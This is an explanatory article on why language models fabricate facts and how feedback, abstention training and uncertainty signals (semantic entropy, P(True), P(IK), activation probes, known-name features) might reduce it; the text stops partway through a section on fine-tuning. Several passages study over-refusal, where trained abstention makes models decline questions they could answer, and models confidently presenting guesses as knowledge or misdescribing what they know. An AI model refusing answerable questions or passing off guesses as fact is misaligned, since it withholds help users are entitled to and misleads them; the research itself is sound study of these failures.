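# Teacher feedback and human interaction as a remedy for hallucination and overconfidence in language models

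## How language models come to fabricate, and what teaching could change

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer in the same fluent prose whether the answer is right or wrong. A *hallucination*, or *fabrication*, is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. Some writers, such as Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also count logical contradictions as hallucinations.

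One proposed remedy is to teach the model roughly like a student, with example answers, grades, corrections and replies to its questions. The teacher may be an expert, a paid rater, an ordinary user, an automatic grader or another language model. How much this can help depends on why models fabricate and on what the teaching changes in them.

A model *abstains* when it says "I don't know" or otherwise declines to give an answer, and it *over-refuses* when it abstains on a question it could have answered correctly. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on answers it gives with 70% confidence.

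### The stages of training

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they feed the model an enormous collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The resulting *base model* continues any text in a likely way and has no particular tendency to be helpful.

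Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through the stages after pretraining, together called *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, people or another model write sample questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a *reward model*, a second model that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

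### Why true text still produces false statements

Models repeat some of the many falsehoods in their training text, but pretraining pushes a model towards fabrication even if every sentence in that text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article written mostly by OpenAI researchers.

Their proof goes by way of a simpler task, telling valid texts from errors. Take all the plausible texts that a model might write and divide them into valid ones and errors. Then make up a test in which half the items come from the training data, and so are valid, while the other half are errors picked at random. For each item the question is: is this output valid? A language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text. Label a text valid if that probability exceeds one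 divided by the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. The theorem ties the two tasks together:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid texts ÷ erroneous texts) − δ

The factor of two arises from both kinds of mistake the sorter can make. If it passes a falsehood as valid, the model writes that falsehood with a probability above one divided by the number of errors. The test counts the same falsehood at only half of one divided by the number of errors, because it gives errors half its weight. If the sorter rejects some true texts, they are among the texts to which the model gives low probability. A calibrated model writes from this low-probability region about as often as real text falls into it, and true texts are so scarce there that nearly everything the model writes from the region is false. The test gives true texts half its weight too, so the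 factor is again two.

The formula subtracts two terms. One is the ratio of valid to erroneous texts, which is usually tiny. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so even if "I don't know" counts as a second valid reply, the ratio is 2 to 364, or about half a percent. The other term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it labels valid and the share of real text that falls among them. Pretraining drives δ towards zero because, whenever a gap remains, scaling all those probabilities up or down would lower the penalty, and training readily finds such a simple improvement. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions support this. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025),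 an earlier version of the article, reprints these measurements.

A base model should therefore fabricate wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. A large model rarely misspells because spelling follows rules, but birthdays follow no rules it could learn. Pretraining also shows the model only text that people wrote, without labels marking statements as true or false, though such labels would not make birthdays predictable either. In OpenAI's analogy, an algorithm given millions of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell the animals apart, but no algorithm could learn to predict pets' birthdays from photographs labeled with those dates.

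### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts of this sort, Kalai and colleagues quantify the problem using a method that Alan Turing devised to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. Many species caught only once suggest that many others have not been caught at all. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

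The same arithmetic applies to facts in training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a base model should fabricate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The fabrications concern birthdays that never appeared in the data, and the share of once-seen facts is used to estimate how common those are. The model may still get the once-seen birthdays right. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats each missing birthday as if it were drawn at random after training ended. No sorter can beat a coin toss on such a date, so the sorting error is at least about half the share of missing facts. The fabrication rate is at least about twice the sorting error, and therefore at least about the full share of missing facts. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises every birthday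 it has seen and picks a random date when it answers about anyone else. Its error rate is almost exactly the share of once-seen facts, so the bound cannot be raised by much.

"At least about" allows for a correction that depends on the size of the data, (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N for N training examples. With a million birthday examples, the correction lowers the guaranteed minimum by nearly 12 percentage points, from 20% to roughly 8%. With a hundred million, the correction is 1.5 points and the minimum is 18%.

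The theorem assumes that all training text is true, that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples, that each fact has only one wording, and that the right answers are random and independent of one another, so that no pattern could reveal them. Kalai and colleagues expect more fabrication, if anything, when the data contain errors, the questions come from elsewhere or a fact has many wordings. Relaxing the randomness assumption, however, helps the model, because some facts can be worked out. For example, one can tell that 2.345754 is smaller than 8.754 without having seen that statement. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original 2024 version of the theorem, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, so a model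 could almost never say anything both new and correct. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle, where truths and falsehoods occur in a fixed proportion. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model produces one discovery for each fabrication. Training a model not to say anything uncertain would therefore also suppress some true statements.

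Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the 2024 framework to prove that any model, whether or not it is calibrated, will hallucinate with high probability if it gives probability to statements outside its training data. Hallucination depends on how much the model generates beyond that data.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models small enough to control. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the proportion of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also grew. Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small neural language models on invented biographies. In one of them, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in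 training worsened calibration but cut hallucination by roughly 40%, apparently by shifting probability towards facts that the model had learned well. However, the model's errors when completing a given prompt levelled off, whereas without the repetition they would have kept falling slowly. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, so the benefit does not carry over from one architecture to another. The experiments support the direction of the theorem's prediction better than its exact size, and they used models far smaller than any current chatbot. The published paper's named reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem.

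Missing facts are one of several sources of error. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The question contains the answer, but the model receives the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Kalai and colleagues think fabricated references to books and articles may have a similar cause, because most publications appear many times on the web, and a model would be expected to make few errors when few of the facts appear only once.

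All of these bounds concern pretrained models. A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It can answer what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) consider the extreme case of a model that says "I don't know" to every prompt. It makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 because real text does not respond to every prompt that way.

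In the theorem, calibration refers to the probabilities with which a model writes texts, not the confidence it states to a user. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than its training text did is badly calibrated in this sense, but its stated confidence can still match how often it is right. Post-training can move a model in that direction, and the question is what kind of feedback does so.

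### The teaching loop

Most methods that people compare to teaching follow the same cycle. The model attempts an answer, a teacher responds, and a training program uses the response to adjust the model's weights and change its next attempt. By contrast, a correction typed into a chat influences later replies in that conversation, but it doesn't change the weights unless the developer later trains on the exchange.

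Teachers can respond to a model's attempt in many ways. An expert can write the answer the model should have given, and fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate it. Developers often collect such answers in advance, without having the model try first. A rater can pick the better of two attempts, as in RLHF, or another model can do so instead. An automatic grader can check an attempt against a known solution and give a score, called a *verifiable reward*. A teacher can also explain in writing what is wrong, or answer a question the model asks. Users give feedback too, through thumbs up, complaints and rephrased requests.

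Each of these supplies a judgement on the model's own output, which pretraining lacks. In their 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences from people or another model makes models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often. They also describe a 2018 algorithm that learns by asking a judge, such as a person, whether particular outputs are valid. It minimizes hallucination with a reasonable number of questions, but needs too much computation to be practical.

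Wrong guesses about birthdays missing from the training data are harder to correct than popular misconceptions. If a model guesses 10 September and the teacher marks it wrong, that rules out one date and leaves 364. The teacher could supply the right date, but that wouldn't help with the millions of other people whose birthdays are missing from the data. The teacher could instead reward the model for abstaining on obscure birthdays in general. This lesson would apply to many more questions, but it wouldn't teach the model any birthdays.

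### What feedback can change, and how to measure it

Feedback can change which questions a model would get right if it had to answer, whether it answers, and how much confidence it expresses. Each of these can change without the others, and a single score usually mixes at least two of them.

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 factual questions. Model A answers every question and gets 50 right. Model B answers 60, gets 45 right, and abstains on the other 40.

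| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 50% | 45% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 50% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses | 100% (50 of 50) | 27% (15 of 55) |
| Right answers as a share of attempts | 50% | 75% |

Model A has higher accuracy, the figure that most benchmarks report, but accuracy rewards guessing. Model B makes fewer than a third as many false statements. The wrong-answer share, which is the proportion of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions, is 100% for A and about a quarter for B. Each of these figures can mislead on its own. A model that abstains on every question has an error rate of zero, and a model with 99 right answers and one wrong answer has a wrong-answer share of 100%, the same as A.

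We also can't tell from the counts whether B has more knowledge than A. B might be A after training that turned 35 of its wrong answers and 5 of its right ones into abstentions. In that case, its knowledge is unchanged and the 5 lost right answers are over-refusals. We would have to make B answer all 100 questions to find out.

Kalai and colleagues ran nearly that experiment on two OpenAI models, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy but gave almost four times as many false answers. The researchers then told both models to make a best guess, with no penalty for mistakes. GPT-5-mini now abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, compared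 with 20.2% and 79.3% for o4-mini. The two models thus had about the same factual knowledge, and GPT-5-mini's low error rate under the ordinary prompt came almost entirely from answering less. This spared users wrong answers to about 56% of the questions and withheld right answers to about 6%.

Stated confidence needs a separate measure, called calibration. Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gives 80% confidence each time. If 16 of the answers are right, the model is calibrated on those questions. If 11 are right, it is correct 55% of the time and overconfident by 25 percentage points. Training could close that gap by teaching the model more answers or by teaching it to report 55% confidence, and a calibration score alone would not show which had happened. Because the score doesn't measure how many answers are right, it is also a poor guide to fabrication. Kalai and colleagues note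 that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. Model A in the table would also get a perfect score if it reported 50% confidence in each of its 100 answers, even though 50 of them would still be wrong.

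## What a model can tell about the limits of its own knowledge

A teacher can train a model to abstain on the right questions only if something in the model differs between questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong. The SimpleQA experiment suggests that such a difference exists. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it answered in its ordinary run, and a comparison with its best-guess run shows that it would have been right on only about 9% of the questions it skipped. If it had abstained at random, the two shares would have been roughly equal.

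Researchers have looked for signals that distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones in how much its answers vary, in its judgements of its own answers and in the numbers it computes while answering. They usually score a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the signal ranks answers, so it can be high even if the signal's percentages are badly calibrated.

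### Agreement between repeated answers

A chatbot normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can produce different answers. If it is asked ten times for a famous person's birthday, the answers should agree, but if the birthday was missing from the training data, it should usually give ten different dates.

Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before they measure the spread. They first sample ten answers to the question. A language model then compares the answers, and two of them go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Adding up the probabilities of the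 answers in a group gives the probability of that meaning, and the spread over meanings is

semantic entropy = − Σ P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

If a developer doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the share of the ten answers in each group can take their place. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy would flag that question even though the answers are worded with equal confidence.

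Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording. The method can raise false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, and the grouping step treated these as different meanings.

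Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. The researchers broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and had a model write questions to which each claim would be the answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions and averaged the entropies for each claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

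Semantic entropy detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change from one random draw to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero, as it would be for a fact the model has learned well.

### The model's estimate of whether it is right

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer a question, then prompted them with the question, the answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model assigns to (A), called *P(True)*, is its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

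P(True) worked best when the prompt also contained worked examples and several of the model's other answers for comparison. Without worked examples it was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With them, answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Models of all sizes were better at judging the answers of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

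The researchers also trained models to estimate *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. To create the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, and an automatic grader compared the answers with the answer key. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict these labels.

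On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. It also responded to information in the prompt, although its training had included only questions without supporting text. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%.

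The share of right answers doesn't always measure knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks a number from that range at random.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models on multiple-choice questions whose last option had been replaced with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Ranking definite answers was evidently easier for the models than recognising that none of them was right, and abstaining requires something closer to that recognition. The researchers also found that a model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but that a single adjustment making them all less extreme largely corrected this on three different tests. RLHF had distorted the model's confidence without erasing the information in it, though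 the researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment can repair.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, at each layer for every token it processes. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses activations to predict something about the text, such as whether the model's answer is correct. To build one, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, record the activations, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict these marks from the activations.

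Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of probe on four models and ten datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. The probe worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions to one small model, Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe had an AUROC of 0.71 on the last token of the reply and 0.85 on the answer tokens, compared with 0.66 for P(True). A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76.

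The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including trivia questions that the model usually got wrong in the same way but answered correctly at least once. In these cases the activations contained information favouring the right answer, but the model generally wrote something else. This suggests that teaching could correct some errors without adding any facts. But the probe itself learned from an answer key, and some of its success may come from patterns in the dataset, such as which kinds of question the model tends to get right.

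### Features for known and unknown names

A successful probe shows that activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do I Know This Entity?* by changing the activations and observing what the model did. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into a small number of active *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable property of the text.

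The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. Some features separated the two groups well across all four categories. The feature that best detected unknown names responded to the invented names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song).

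To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every question, and it even declined a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that nothing could activate this feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent a fact about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

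Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Google's later fine-tuning included examples of refusals, and the same features then influenced when the chat model refused. Fine-tuning appears to have connected an existing distinction to a new behaviour. This is the most direct evidence here that a model already has some information about the limits of its knowledge, which a teacher can train it to use.

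However, when the researchers asked Gemma "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, allowing only yes or no, it leaned towards yes even for unknown names. Strengthening the features shifted these replies only slightly. A model can therefore use a signal to decide whether to answer and still describe its own knowledge wrongly.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented fact

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how features influence one another as the model produces a reply. In their account, the model refuses by default because a "can't answer" circuit is active from the start, and features for known names, such as Michael Jordan, switch it off. The Gemma results fit this only in part, because in Gemma the unknown-name feature affected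 refusals much more than the known-name feature did. In both models, though, whether the model answers depends partly on whether it recognises the name.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact that the user wants. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* illustrates this with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Suppose a model has seen his name many times during pretraining but hasn't retained the title of any paper he wrote, and a user asks for one. The name is common enough to activate the known-name features. These features suppress the "can't answer" circuit even though they carry no information about his papers, so the model answers.

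These models recall facts using components called *attention heads*, which copy information from one part of the text to another. In Gemma, certain heads move facts associated with a name to the place where the answer will appear. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the known-name feature makes these heads attend more to the name, and strengthening the unknown-name feature makes them attend less. In the Karpathy example, the heads would probably retrieve no title, only looser associations such as neural networks or computer vision. With refusal suppressed, the most likely next tokens would be those that begin a plausible title in his field, and after a few words the rest would follow easily, giving the user a specific, fluent and false answer.

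Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, hypothesises that hallucinations often arise when something wrongly suppresses the default refusal. This may explain many errors about people and works, but not miscounted letters, where the model has no name to recognise.

The example also shows how a teacher who marks the invented title wrong can cause over-refusal. If training makes refusal harder to switch off whenever Karpathy's name appears, the model will also decline questions about him that it could have answered. To avoid this, it would have to learn which facts about him it knows, and recognizing his name isn't enough for that.

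### Why ignorance is hard to represent

Unlike "Paris is the capital of France," the statement "I don't know who wrote this book" may be true of one model and false of another, so nobody can decide whether it is the right reply without testing the model in question.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is in general. They trained two models of the same size on different text. In a test set of trivia questions, there were 650 that only model A answered correctly and 826 that only model B did. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's averaged 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only A got right. Each model gave higher estimates for its own successes, but only by 5 percentage points for A and 7 for B.

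In a further test, they fine-tuned both models to predict A's record and found no difference in performance. In predicting B's record, B had an AUROC of 0.872 and A had 0.846. On the questions that separate the two models, then, P(IK) contains only a little information specific to one of them.

Further training changes which facts a model can recall. If a developer tests a model, labels a question "unknown" and later trains the model on a document containing the answer, the label becomes wrong. Training can also weaken facts that the model once recalled reliably. Developers who label examples for abstention training based on what a model knows therefore need to test the current version of the model.

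Pretraining does little to teach a model what it doesn't know, because the text reflects what its writers knew. A person who writes "I don't know" on a forum is describing their own ignorance, and no web page can list the facts that a future model will fail to learn from it. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary web text, the same feature responds to passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a patient whose condition the police did not disclose. The model seems to reuse a general notion of missing information, but the information in those passages is not public, while a fact the model lacks may be easy to find online.

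A model may rely on familiarity as a substitute for knowledge because familiarity is easy to learn from text. Text usually contains many facts about a common name and none about a misspelled or invented one. A misfire like the Karpathy one is most likely with names that a model recognises but knows little about. Ferrando and colleagues left out names for which a model got only one fact right, so they tested their known-name and unknown-name features on fairly clear-cut examples.

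Confidently held false beliefs are even harder to detect. If a model has absorbed a common misconception from its training text, repeated samples will agree, and P(True) is likely to be high. Orgad and colleagues provide some evidence that activations are also of little help in such cases. They trained probes to recognise different patterns of error from a single answer. The probes for recognising questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

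### How well the signals transfer to new topics

A signal is most useful to a teacher on questions that have no answer key. But P(IK) and activation probes must be trained on questions that do have one, so their value depends on how well they transfer. Kadavath and colleagues measured this by training P(IK) on trivia alone and testing it on other tasks. They compared the results with those of a version trained on the first four tasks in the table. Neither version was trained on the maths word problems.

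| Test | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

When the model was trained only on trivia, its ranking of questions from new tasks ranged from excellent on arithmetic to little better than chance on story completion. Calibration suffered more, with mostly underconfident estimates on new tasks and uniformly low ones on story completion. Even on arithmetic, its percentages were far less accurate than those of the version trained on arithmetic. Wider training helped on every task, though on the maths problems it replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

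Orgad and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5 but rarely did better than a simple calculation from the probabilities of the answer tokens, which requires no probe, so the scores are weak evidence of a general signal of truth. Probes transferred better between datasets that call for similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a kind of task. A probe trained on trivia might therefore help with history questions but would be a poor guide to errors in reasoning.

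Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled examples. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, it outperformed both P(True), which averaged 0.698, and a classifier based on the model's final activations, which averaged 0.687. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller in more capable models. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), methods based on uncertainty don't depend on labelled data but often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence.

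In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested these methods on errors of that kind. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question names two people, gives a description that fits both, and then adds a fact that rules one out. In a simplified example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact is that the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because his name is strongly associated with relativity.

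The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately, to check whether the model knew them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low reasoning effort, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across eight configurations of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. The models had answered both questions wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors. Complete ignorance of the relevant facts therefore can't explain most of these errors.

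Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so a simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors either. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models follow strong associations between a person and a particular field, award or institution. They could not inspect the models' training data, so this remains an interpretation.

On the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528, barely better than chance, and three detectors based on activations scored between 0.569 and 0.657. The questions were designed to be confusing and offered only two choices, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use. But they show that a signal that works on ordinary trivia can fail almost completely when a model is wrong for a different reason.

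Outside evidence made the same errors much easier to find. A fact-checking model that compared the answer with the full profiles of both scientists raised the AUROC to 0.987. Giving the profiles to the answering model beforehand prevented nearly all the errors. Six of the eight configurations made none, and the worst was wrong on 3.4% of the questions.

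## Teaching by example, and why expert answers can teach guessing

The most direct way to teach a model is supervised fine-tuning on expert-written answers. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that this can teach a model to fabricate even if every answer is true.

The technology news site The Decoder reported his argument with two questions about *Star Wars*. Suppose one training example pairs a question about the film's genre with the answer "sci-fi". The model almost certainly learned that fact in pretraining, so the example teaches it to answer such questions from memory. Suppose another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", but the model never learned that title. Fine-tuning still trains it to give one, and it learns to name a film in answer to other questions whether or not it remembers any. Careful writing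 can't prevent this, because both example answers are correct and the expert doesn't know which facts the model has learned.

Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), a written restatement of Schulman's talk, adds the opposite case. Many developers at the time trained small models to copy ChatGPT's answers. This would teach a small model to make things up when ChatGPT had a fact that it lacked, and to withhold facts it did have when ChatGPT declined to answer. Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already described the general problem. A teacher's confidence matches the teacher's own information, so a student that copies the confidence without the information has to guess the missing part and then presents the guess as knowledge.

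Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. Fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout the model, so training on "Solo" might just teach the model the fact, as pretraining would have. And in OpenAI's published tests of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained only on examples hallucinated less than the base models. But the two groups differed in many ways. To test Schulman's claim, an experiment has to vary only how many of the example answers are new to the model.

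### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran that experiment on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. Their questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they gave it each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 were wrong, which was true of 36% of the questions.

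They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on facts that appeared in none of the datasets. The copies always answered, so every miss was a false statement.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every answer in the training data, but it had become worse at other questions, and the loss was larger the more unknown facts the data contained. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relation in a fitted formula:

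accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If newly learned unknown facts make up a tenth of the training data, the formula predicts that accuracy will be about 0.8 percentage points lower. The pattern also held, more weakly, for seven kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning the locations of obscure places made the model worse at naming founders.

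Another comparison used datasets that each contained only one category of fact. A fact was "always recalled" if the model's most likely answer was right with all ten sets of worked examples, and "sometimes recalled" if it was right with only some of them.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy, short training | Accuracy, long training | Accuracy on always-recalled facts, short training | Accuracy on always-recalled facts, long training |
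|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training barely reduced accuracy when the model already knew the facts it was trained on, but long training on unknown facts made it fail on almost half of the questions it had previously answered most reliably. The best examples were facts that the model recalled only sometimes, apparently because they taught it to retrieve facts it knew less well.

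The model eventually learned the new facts but also fabricated more about other things, which answers the objection that it would simply learn them. These results don't prove that it had learned a habit of guessing, though. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work that suggests another mechanism, in which the words of a newly learned answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that had just learned "Solo" would then tend to give it in reply to other questions. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only short answers and only one model, which is now several generations old.

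Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or by removing examples that contain facts the model hasn't already learned. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. But a dataset without unfamiliar facts also has no questions that the model should answer with "I don't know".

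### The fallback answer

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from training examples whose answers it can't recall. The model can still lower its training penalty by learning which answers are common among such examples. Suppose the correct letter is B for half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions and C for the other half. A model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25% has an average penalty of 1.39. Giving B and C 50% each lowers the penalty to 0.69, even if the model knows none of the answers. Kang and colleagues proposed that fine-tuned models learn this kind of blind guess and use it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

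They built that dataset and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, on it. On familiar questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. For a copy trained on data in which all four letters were equally common, the predictions moved towards an even split among the four.

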